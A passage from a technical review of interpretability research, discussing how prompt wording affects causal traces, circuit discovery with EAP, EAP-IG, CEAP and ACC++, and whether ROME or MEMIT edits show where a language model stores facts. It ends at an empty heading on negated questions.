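The replacement test shows how a new phrasing could move a fact from one group to another. GPT-2 XL completes "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada", although Balo Windhair does not exist, so the words "has a citizenship of" seem to be enough to produce that answer. With a real Canadian's name in that template, the model could answer correctly without recalling anything about the person, while another template might make it rely on the name. "Downtown" may play a similar role for the Space Needle. This link between phrasing and trace is an inference, because Saynova and colleagues did not compare traces of the same fact under two phrasings that fell into different groups.

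Within the recall group, rewording does not seem to shift the traces much. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 recall prompts cover only 191 facts, about seven phrasings each, and their average trace still has a clear peak. But most of the templates start with the name, so the activations at the name are the same across those templates. This makes the result weaker evidence about phrasings that put other words first.

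### Confidence as a rival explanation

A new phrasing can also change the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to the right answer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, provide the best evidence that a change in confidence can alter a trace without moving its site. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes, using the words on both sides. Park and Jo traced facts in two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, and in two ordinary models of similar size. They divided each model's correctly answered facts into thirds by the probability of the answer. The table shows how much of the probability lost to noise was recovered at the trace's peak.

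| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Dream 7B | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

In all twelve cases, the peak was in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token. The peaks were strongest for the facts the model predicted most confidently, but they were in the same place.

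This could explain some of the variation that Benz and colleagues found. When a peak is low and broad, small disturbances can shift its highest point by a few layers. In the Eiffel Tower prompts, the model is probably more confident after "in the city of", which calls for a city, than after "in the middle of", which allows many other continuations. A researcher who reported only the layer with the highest value would then see a shift between layers, even though the main change was in how sharp the peak was.

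Confidence can also make the site appear to move from the name to the end of the prompt, where a typical trace has its second peak. Saynova and colleagues found that the end of the prompt had larger effects when the answer's probability was low. This is compatible with Park and Jo's result, because the peak at the name can stay in place while the one at the end becomes larger than it. Part of the difference between recall and guessing may therefore be a difference in confidence, which researchers could test by comparing the two groups at equal probability. Park and Jo made this kind of comparison between models, and the diffusion models' peaks remained weaker than those of their ordinary counterparts at every probability level.

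Lower confidence is a less convincing explanation for the low overlap between the knowledge neurons found with different phrasings. A neuron's score is a difference between two probabilities, so lower confidence should reduce the scores and leave fewer neurons above a fixed threshold, but it would not by itself bring different neurons into the set. Lower confidence also cannot explain why an erasure that works for one phrasing usually fails for the others.

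Park and Jo's evidence about phrasing is also limited because their thirds contain different facts, not the same facts in different words. They averaged the traces within each third, and for MLPs and attention they restored ten layers at a time. A shift of four layers between two phrasings of one fact, such as from layer 16 to layer 12, could easily disappear in such averages.

The site may differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced 100 facts in each model they tested. At the last subject token, early MLPs had the largest effects in GPT and Llama models, while attention in the earliest layers had the largest effects in Qwen2.5 1.5B and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Park and Jo found that early attention also contributed in the larger Qwen2.5 7B, but less than the MLPs did. If attention to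 the tokens before the last one contributes more in small Qwen models, words before the name could affect their traces differently from those of GPT-2 XL, the only model in which Benz and colleagues compared phrasings.

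## Comparing circuits across prompt templates

Causal traces and knowledge-neuron searches point to individual sites in a model. To explain how a model performs a whole task, such as choosing between "is" and "are", researchers look for a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them. They usually generate their prompts from templates, so the circuit they find may depend on which templates they wrote.

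### How researchers find a circuit

In most of these studies, the components are attention heads and MLPs. A connection, or *edge*, runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) counts 32,491 possible edges in GPT-2 Small.

The search uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt calls for one answer, and the corrupted prompt changes the word or number that determines that answer. Three tasks recur throughout this research.

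| Task | Clean prompt | Change in the corrupted prompt | Right answer to the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | The book on the table | "book" becomes "books" | A singular verb |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to | A third name replaces the second "Jack" | Kelly |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13 | "1345" becomes "1301" | A number above 45 |

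Researchers first score every edge. An edge's exact score is how much the output changes when they replace its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. Computing this takes at least one run per edge and prompt, so most studies estimate the score from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each activation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the difference in the edge's activation between the two prompts. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps from one prompt to the other, much as the search for knowledge neurons does.

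Averaging each edge's score over all the prompts can hide differences between templates. Suppose half the prompts use one template and give edge A a score of 10 and edge B a score of 0, the other half use a second template and do the reverse, and every prompt gives edge C a score of 6. The averages are 5, 5 and 6, so C ranks first although it isn't the most important edge for any prompt.

Next, they keep the edges whose averages are furthest from zero, up to a chosen number, and drop any that lead nowhere. Finally, they test whether this circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour. They run the clean prompt again, but every edge outside the circuit keeps its activation from the corrupted prompt. If $M$ is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the wrong one, then

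$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full effect of changing the prompt, and a score of 0 means it reproduces none of it.

Researchers usually compare two circuits by computing the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 edges have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or about 0.33.

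### New samples of prompts

Méloux and colleagues first computed exact edge scores in GPT-2 Small, which vary only with the prompt. An edge's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, so the same edge can matter a lot for one prompt and little for another from the same task. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The selection step can then include one edge in the circuit and exclude another even when their average scores differ only slightly.

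To see how much this changes the final circuit, they made 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, drawing prompts from the original set with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. EAP-IG circuits from different resamples had an average overlap of 0.561. On average, a circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 44% of prompts, which they call the circuit error. With paraphrased prompts, the overlap was 0.799 and the error was 15%.

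These averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. Here are the five cases that appear in both tests.

| Model and task | Overlap: resampled / paraphrased | Circuit error: resampled / paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.67 / 0.89 | 11% / 1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 0.39 / 0.88 | 66% / 16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, IOI | 0.34 / 0.74 | 69% / 18% |
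| Llama 3.2 1B, greater-than | 0.42 / 0.64 | 21% / 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, greater-than | 0.33 / 0.85 | 21% / 17% |

Comparing paraphrasing with the bootstrap is probably unfair, because the bootstrap seems to have started from different or harder data. It would be strange if rewording prompts disturbed a circuit less than resampling them from the same set, and when Méloux and colleagues generated new prompts instead of resampling old ones, the error for Llama 3.2 1B on IOI was also low, at 15%. A better comparison is between paraphrased and newly generated prompts, which had average circuit overlaps of 0.80 and 0.75 respectively in these five cases, so paraphrasing changed the circuits no more than generating new prompts did.

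The circuits were also very small, with between 1 and 26 edges under one common configuration of EAP-IG. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 0.75. GPT-2 Small's circuit for subject-verb agreement had only one edge, so its overlap of 1.00 is meaningless. In the two Llama models, the circuits for this task disagreed with the full model on at least three quarters of the resampled prompts. Even a stable circuit is weak evidence of where the model performs a task if it performs the task this badly itself.

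### New templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes this resampling variance from two other problems. Rephrasing variance is the change in a circuit when researchers reword the prompts. Sample-wise variance is the change in one circuit's faithfulness from prompt to prompt.

A new scoring method, CEAP, reduced resampling variance. The older method, EAP-IG, multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient, which can rank edges wrongly. In a scaled-up version of the paper's counterexample, an activation rises by 1, then 3, then 1 as the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, while the gradient is 1, then 0, then 1. The edge changes the output by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 5 × 2/3 = 3.3, ranking it above an edge whose true effect is 3. CEAP multiplies each step's change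 by that step's gradient before adding the products, which gives the correct score of 2.

Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the circuits found from each set. In two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about as faithful. At least some of the instability under resampling is therefore estimation error and not a property of the model.

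The variation in faithfulness scores between individual prompts was mostly an artefact of the formula. For one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed the model's effect by 27%, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80 times the size of the effect. The formula divides by how much the model's preference changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one, so when that change is close to zero, even a small error produces an extreme score. A very poor score on one rewording is therefore weak evidence that the circuit fails there.

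Circuits still varied with phrasing. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in each task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Random variation between prompts cannot explain this split, because it would also make circuits within a group differ.

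Grammar may be one reason the model uses different edges for the two groups of templates. In "The book on the table", the noun the verb must agree with comes early, so attention has to move its number to the end of the prompt. In "The teachers the parent", which might continue "likes", that noun is the last token, so its number is already available where the model predicts the verb. If the two groups follow this distinction, the edges differ because the tasks differ, not just the wording.

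The circuits for the Greater-than task form a continuum instead of separate groups. The "templates" in this task differ only in the tens digit of the starting year, so the result is evidence that circuits depend on the input, but not that they depend on phrasing.

Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 version of Méloux and colleagues' paper as showing that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits. The figures in the 2026 version don't support that as a general rule. But those figures come from circuits averaged over whole datasets, and they don't include paraphrases of prompts for the agreement task, where Wu and colleagues found the sharpest division. Both teams could be right about the cases they tested.

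### Models with fewer connections

A model with fewer weights might have to reuse one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this with small code models whose training had forced most weights to zero. In one task, the model closes a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the other, it continues either "else" or "elif" in a Python program.

Circuits from different templates overlapped no more in a sparse model than in a dense model with similar test loss. On the quotation task, the overlap was 0.37 in the dense model and 0.31 in the sparse one, and on the "else" and "elif" task it was 0.39 in both. Among sparse models, cutting the nonzero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the "else" and "elif" task. However, the overlap between circuits for the two different tasks also rose,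 so the smaller models may simply use more of their components for several purposes.

These overlaps are low, but even circuits from different templates share many more edges than chance would predict. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges, and two random selections of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.03.

### A circuit that failed on another prompt

Low overlap would matter most if someone used a circuit found with one wording to control the model on another and was misled. Wu and colleagues give one such case in GPT-2 Small. They found a circuit with 712 edges on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and one with 754 edges on "The teachers the parent". The two circuits had an overlap of 0.126.

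| | Senators prompt | Teachers prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model's margin for the right verbs | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| With the prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| With the other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The negative number means that the model preferred the wrong verbs. Wu and colleagues describe this as an attempt to encourage plural verbs that instead encouraged singular ones. However, the teachers prompt they print calls for a singular verb, which would mean that the attempt was to encourage singular verbs and it encouraged plural ones.

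It is less clear that the circuit pushed the model the wrong way. In this test, edges outside the circuit keep their activations from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which takes the opposite verb. A circuit that did nothing would leave the model at the corrupted prompt's margin, which is probably negative. Wu and colleagues don't report that margin, so −0.224 could mean that the transferred circuit reversed the effect or only that it failed to produce it. Either result would be a failure for anyone relying on the circuit.

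Transfer in the other direction worked much better. The teachers circuit seems to have preserved most of the model's margin on the senators prompt, even though the deciding noun is near the start of that prompt. This counts against the simplest version of the grammatical explanation, in which the teachers circuit cannot carry a noun's number forward. It also shows that two circuits can share few edges and still perform some of the same functions.

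### One head with different inputs

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging by tracing a circuit for each prompt from a single run, without patching. Its method, ACC++, starts from the components that directly affect the answer. When an attention head attends from one token to another, the method looks for the earlier components, and the directions in their outputs, that cause it to do so. It removes these contributions one at a time, largest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions, called *signals*, become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the search further back in the model.

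One study applied ACC++ to indirect object identification (IOI) prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders. The recipient is named first in ABBA prompts ("Justin and Daniel … Daniel gave a snack to") and second in BABA prompts ("Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to"). GPT-2 Small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear subgroups by wording. In Pythia 160M, the circuits formed smaller groups that followed the wording. A change in wording can therefore alter the circuit in one model and hardly affect it in another.

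The difference in GPT-2 Small comes partly from the main inputs to head 9 in layer 9, which helps copy the right name to the output in both orders. In the BABA example, four earlier heads mark Kelly with a feature that ACC++ labels "second item in a parallel pair". This label doesn't fit Justin, who comes first, and in ABBA the head relies on more general cues about repeated structures. Many other signals are the same in both orders.

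A researcher who reported only the head would find the same site for both name orders, while one who reported the edges would find two circuits. Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts share components but often use language-specific signals. Their circuits group first by name order and then by language.

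The descriptions of the signals are tentative, because one language model wrote them and another judged them. In GPT-2 Small, 63% of signals had a meaningful description by Franco and colleagues' statistical test, compared with 31% in Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce a signal, so circuits that look different could depend on the same earlier computation, and circuits that look the same could depend on different ones.

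### Is a complete circuit possible?

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly many templates and different templates activate different circuits. But many templates could share a circuit. If every IOI wording led GPT-2 Small to use one of two circuits, researchers could cover the whole task by describing both. They would need to test more templates to learn whether the number of circuits stays small, and the many small groups in Pythia 160M suggest that it might not.

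Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether circuits carry over between versions of a task. They used GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and varied the prompts' syntax, complexity or subject matter. For each pair of versions, they checked whether the circuit found on one was about as faithful on the other as that version's own circuit.

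| Result | Pairs | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits carry over | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one carries over | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither carries over | 7 | 0.45 |

Circuits carried over in both directions for only about a third of the pairs, so a researcher can't assume that a circuit found with one version of a prompt explains the model's behaviour on another. However, complete failure was rare, and some changes went well beyond phrasing, such as adding a third person to an IOI prompt. The overlap between circuits barely distinguished pairs that worked in both directions from those that worked in only one, so it is a poor substitute for testing whether a circuit carries over.

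Mixing all the templates doesn't solve the problem either, because a circuit can be faithful to many templates by containing several mechanisms. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model uses only one. Rai and colleagues combined an addition task with one in which Llama 3.1 8B had to recall which object was in which box. The addition circuit scored −0.17 for faithfulness on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and most of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits.

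Franco and colleagues present the circuit for a single prompt as a workable unit of analysis. This avoids blending mechanisms, but a circuit for one prompt doesn't predict what the model will do with another. Their circuits fall into groups, which supports using a unit between one prompt and all of them. Rai and colleagues propose finding such groups first, by clustering prompts with similar edge scores, and then finding one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses and check them by testing each circuit on the other clusters' prompts.

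### Is there a stable core?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap scores count every edge equally and might hide a stable "functional core" surrounded by edges that vary from circuit to circuit. Their data somewhat support this idea. They found 330 circuits in GPT-2 Small while varying the data and several settings of the method. Of the 464 edges that appeared at least once, seven appeared in more than 70% of circuits, and about half appeared in fewer than 10%.

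Some edges also stay in place when a prompt is reworded. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports circuits of about 500 edges each for one IOI prompt and its paraphrases, with 66 edges appearing in all of them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines prompts that ask larger models, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 3 12B, to rate a text. In one Qwen case, circuits for two wordings of the instruction overlapped by 0.75, compared with the 0.65 to 0.70 typical of circuits from two halves of the same data. Changing both the wording and the label names lowered the overlap, in one case to 0.39.

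Recurring edges could still contribute little to the model's behaviour. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They ran five Pythia models (up to 1.4 billion parameters) on sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the model should continue with D. Each letter stands for an ordinary lower-case word that is a single token. Some sequences used rare words and others common ones, so token rarity changed while the task stayed the same.

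In the largest model, circuits from different frequency ranges had an average overlap of 0.37. But circuits from two samples within the same range overlapped by 0.39, so most of the difference was not due to rarity. The edges shared by all five test conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in that model. Adding the edges shared by at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest.

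The team also added the edges found for only one frequency range to the shared ones. In the largest model, these edges improved accuracy on the other ranges 97% as much as on the range they came from. Apparently, they provide spare routes for the same computation, and the search selects among them almost at random. As a check, the team trained small models to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

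This is the best evidence for a stable core. It also suggests that rarity, which confounds many experiments with altered casing and retokenized words, doesn't by itself make a model copy words differently. But Bayat Makou and colleagues did not vary the template, and reordering a sentence may change the computation it requires, while using a rarer word does not. Rai and colleagues' one-way transfers suggest that reordering sometimes has this effect. Their circuits all contained the same share of each model's edges, so a circuit can't have carried over just because it was larger.

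A core can also be stable across prompts because the model uses it for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 89% of each prompt's circuit. But removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit; the average difference was 0.7 percentage points. The shared components were mostly whole MLPs.

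Individual neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own neurons did far more damage than removing another task's, but the neurons that recurred across prompts made up a median of only 4% of each prompt's circuit. Anyone who wants to edit or erase a behaviour therefore has to choose between sites that recur across prompts but also serve other tasks and sites that are specific to the task but change with the prompt.

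## Editing experiments as a test of location

After tracing a fact to a layer, researchers often test the claimed location by changing the weights there and prompting the model again. If the model now completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris", they take this as evidence that the layer held the fact. They call this approach *locate-then-edit*.

A successful edit shows that the edited site can change the model's answer, but not that the model got its original answer from that site or that editing another site would have worked less well. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a new value written into one layer can outweigh what the other layers contribute.

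### Traced layers and edited layers

If an edit works because it hits the place where the model keeps a fact, it should work best on facts with strong traces at the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tests this prediction on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Hase and colleagues traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it at nine of the model's 28 layers, one layer at a time. If $P$ is the probability of the new answer, their score for an edit is the share of the possible gain that it achieved:

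$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{1 - P_{\text{before}}}$$

This score was almost unrelated to the strength of the trace at the same layer. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the trace raised this only to 94.8%. For many facts, the trace peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range researchers usually edit.

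ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, a trace has little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the gap between the last layer and the rest. But the high scores are still a problem for using editing to confirm a location, because an edit at almost any layer would have seemed to confirm that layer.

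Hase and colleagues also tested methods other than ROME and tasks that left more variation to explain, such as strengthening or suppressing a fact. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the trace added at most 3.2 percentage points. The trace helped most when they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise on the subject's name, the same input a causal trace uses. Part of the mismatch may therefore arise because tracing and ordinary editing use different inputs.

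In one example, Benz and colleagues edited Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL and got similar results at layer 7, which they had identified by tracing, and at layer 17, their software's default. If the trace restored ten MLPs at once, it covered about layers 3 to 12, so the width of that band can't explain why editing layer 17 also worked.

Hase and colleagues suggest that editing one layer can override information the model gathers over five or ten others. They find this surprising because swapping a model's layers usually does great damage, and they leave the explanation open.

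In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) draw a different conclusion from similar evidence. They used MEMIT, a successor of ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, and found that it worked about equally well whichever five layers they edited. They conclude that the model stores knowledge across the whole network. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. If an edit can override other layers, it will succeed almost anywhere, even when the model stores the fact in one place.

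### The best edit at a random site

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how a control meant to separate good sites from bad ones can mislead. They studied truthfulness instead of single facts. Their model was Alpaca 7B, a fine-tuned version of the first Llama 7B, and their dataset was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

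Wang and Veitch started from an existing method called inference-time intervention. It trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Shifting the outputs of those heads along the direction that separates true answers from false ones makes the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads, the effect was much weaker and often not noticeable. By the usual standard, this result confirmed that the 16 selected heads were special.

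However, the method computes its edit from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. A head with an inaccurate probe may also get a badly estimated edit. To compare the sites fairly, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each one. They trained a small change on pairs of true and false answers, and allowed it to write only through a chosen set of heads $S$:

$$r' = r + (a \cdot o)\sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

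Here $r$ is the residual stream that the layer would normally produce, $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W_h$ maps the output of head $h$ into the residual stream. The vectors $a$ and $b_h$ are learned.

With this method, the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the attention weights without restricting the heads, but random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted training, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample was typical, about 200 of the 1,024 heads could each serve as the "location" of truthfulness, though 24 heads are too few for a precise estimate.

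These edits are less local than they sound, because the factor $a \cdot o$ reads from all 32 heads in the layer. The sum restricts only where the edit writes, so even a "single-head" edit can use information from the other 31 heads. The heads also weren't all interchangeable, since 19 of the 24 did worse. The heads with accurate probes kept a slight advantage when the model ranked fixed answers instead of writing its own. Truthfulness is probably also more widely spread through a model than a single fact about a building.

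Still, the experiment makes it hard to accept a successful edit alone as evidence of location. At a minimum, researchers would have to show that equally well-optimised edits fail at other sites. Wang and Veitch point out that a stricter claim needs more evidence. For example, monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads requires those heads to be necessary for it, which a successful edit there doesn't establish.

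### What a trace can still predict

Hase and colleagues argue that a trace measures where the model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas an edit measures where changing the weights has the desired effect. On this view, a researcher can't use an edit to verify a trace, or a trace to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues' result is therefore no reason to reject Meng and colleagues' finding that MLPs at the last subject token matter for recall.

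Edits are much more sensitive to the choice of token than to the choice of layer, which supports this reply. Deng and colleagues used the KEBench benchmark to compare edits at the subject with edits at the last token of the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the original question and to a paraphrase of it.

| Method | Edit at the subject: original / paraphrase | Edit at the question's last token: original / paraphrase |
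|---|---|---|
| ROME | 77.9 / 68.4 | 44.1 / 23.6 |
| MEMIT | 74.8 / 64.3 | 37.6 / 27.1 |

Moving ROME's edit to the end of the question lowered its score by 34 points on the original question and 45 on the paraphrase. The theory of keys predicts the larger drop on paraphrases, because every word in the question affects the key at that position, so a paraphrase can easily produce a key that doesn't match the edit.

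The lower score on the original question needs another explanation, and the choice of layer may be part of it. Information about the subject reaches the end of a prompt mostly in later layers, so an edit in an early layer may happen before that information arrives. A fair comparison would use the best layer for each token.

Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Relation Also Knows*, provide some evidence that an edit at the end of the prompt can work in a later layer. They repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL but added noise to the words that express the relation, such as "was born in", instead of to the name. The strongest effects then appeared at the last relation token, in MLPs from the early to the middle-late layers. The site a trace identifies therefore depends on which words the experimenter adds noise to. The last relation token was also the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction,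 so a strong effect there is not very surprising.

They then edited a middle-late layer at that token, with an added constraint to protect other subjects. This was competitive with edits at the name on the usual measures, and over 30% better at preserving the subject's other facts. Edits at the name can badly disrupt those facts. When ROME changed the citizenship of the German footballer Marco Reus to British, the model also gave British-related answers to questions about his wife. The name comes before the relation, so an edit there cannot depend on whether the prompt is about citizenship or marriage.

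### Single-token names at the start of a prompt

Some ROME edits do far more damage than a spillover. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that a single edit can make a model collapse, and that this happened in all three models tested on CounterFact. A collapsed model may repeat one word endlessly. In the worst case that Yang and colleagues measured in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose from 69 to about 26,000.

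Yang and colleagues found that in nearly all of these edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single token and the first word of the prompt.

The cause is that ROME's released code mixes averaged and plain keys. The formula divides the weight change by the averaged key's similarity to itself, but the code divides it by the averaged key's similarity to the plain key, which has no random text before the name. For most names, the two keys are similar enough that this makes little difference.

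The first token of a text has no earlier tokens to draw on, and in GPT-2 XL the keys of different first tokens are nearly alike. At the edited layer, they lie at an average distance of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. If "China" opens the prompt, its plain key falls in this tight cluster, but its averaged key falls outside because it is computed from texts where "China" follows other words. The edit divides by the similarity between the two keys, which is close to zero in this case, so the weight change becomes very large. In GPT-2 XL, the divisor averaged 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse and 9.60 for normal ones.

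A name with two or more tokens avoids this, because ROME takes its key from the name's last token, which can't be the first token of the text. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also avoid it, because their tokenizers put a special marker before every text, so a name is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, the same edits made these models collapse as well.

The explanation doesn't cover a few collapses specific to Llama 2 7B, all with subjects that end in a full stop. Nobody has explained these, but they involve only 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 examples.

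Benz and colleagues checked the main explanation on three new edits to GPT-2 XL.

| Edit | Tokens in the subject | Place in the prompt | Perplexity after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka is located to the south of *Australia* | More than one | Start | Almost unchanged |
| The capital of Germany is *Paris* | One | Middle | Normal |
| China is located on the continent of *Antarctica* | One | Start | About 50 times higher |

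The three edits also differ in country and fact, so a cleaner test would put "China" at the start of one prompt and in the middle of another. But all three results fit the explanation, and the China edit no longer caused a collapse when Benz and colleagues used corrected code.

The two corrected versions by Gupta and colleagues helped most when the team made 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another, since a single bad edit can ruin all the others. The overall editing score was 57.5 with the original code, 80.2 with averaged keys and 75.6 with plain keys.

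The correction prevents the collapse, but with averaged keys Yang and colleagues got the new answer in only 5% of the cases that had previously caused collapse in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J. When they put random text before the prompt, success rose to 100% in both models. The new fact was in the weights, but a name in first position produced the wrong key to retrieve it. An edit computed from the plain key should work when "China" opens the text and fail elsewhere.

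The edit's success depended on whether any token came before the name "China", not on the layer, the spelling or how the name was split into tokens. A researcher who saw only the failed edit might have wrongly concluded that the model stores facts about China in another layer.

### Other names for the subject

CounterFact's paraphrases keep the exact wording of the subject, so a high score on them doesn't show that an edit carries over to another name for the same subject. For instance, Benz and colleagues successfully edited Llama 3.1 8B to give Berlin as the capital of "Madagaskar", but that result doesn't show that the edit also works for the spelling "Madagascar".

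Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether edits still held when the subject was called by another name. After changing a fact about the musician Prince, for example, they asked about "Prince Roger Nelson". They tried ROME, MEMIT and an older method on models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, and compared them with stating the new fact in the prompt. Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% in every setting.

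Cohen and colleagues' result looks much better than Yan and colleagues' result for Llama 2 7B, where ROME's edits carried over to only about 61% of rephrased subjects. The choice of test cases probably explains some of the difference. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded under the original name, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. This second filter favours aliases that the model already connects with the subject. The aliases also came from Wikidata, a public database, while a language model wrote Yan and colleagues' rephrasings. Cohen and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if the new fact appeared anywhere in the model's next 20 tokens.

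An edit can therefore carry over well to names the model knows, but less well to unusual descriptions of the same thing. Edits also carry over to aliases more easily than to facts that follow from the edited one. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's average accuracy was only 27% on the logical consequences of an edit, such as who a person's siblings are after the edit changes their mother.

### Contexts that bring back the old answer

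Text placed before a prompt can undo an edit that otherwise works. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this *superficial editing*. In their example, an edited Llama 3 8B correctly completes "The President of the United States is" with the new answer, Donald Trump. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model reverts to the old answer, Joe Biden.

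They tried three kinds of context: a question like this one, the old answer repeated, and the Wikipedia summary of the old answer. The table shows how often each brought back the old answer in Llama 3 8B. All three editing methods succeeded 100% of the time without the added context. AlphaEdit is a newer method designed to protect unrelated facts.

| Method | Question | Repetition | Wikipedia summary |
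|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 38% | 62% | 55% |
| MEMIT | 37% | 40% | 53% |
| AlphaEdit | 35% | 68% | 73% |

Gupta and colleagues' corrected version of ROME did no better than the original. Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases that had shown the problem, so the percentages on it don't estimate how often edits fail in ordinary use.

To find the cause, the researchers copied the residual stream from a run with the misleading context into a run without it, one token and layer at a time. Copying an early layer at the last subject token made the new answer less likely. The theory predicts some weakening, since text before the name changes the name's key. But the old answer never ranked above the new one at that token in the early layers. It ranked higher only at the end of the prompt, in later layers, where certain attention heads introduced it. After a ROME edit, switching off those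 heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads hold the original knowledge. Their experiments don't rule out the simpler explanation that the heads copy the old answer from the prompt, since it appears in all three kinds of context. A control could use the prompt "Is Angela Merkel the President of the U.S.?" instead. If the edited model then answered "Angela Merkel" about as often, copying would be enough to explain the result. If it returned to Joe Biden, whom the prompt no longer mentions, the old fact must have survived somewhere the edit didn't change.

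### Negated and true-or-false questions

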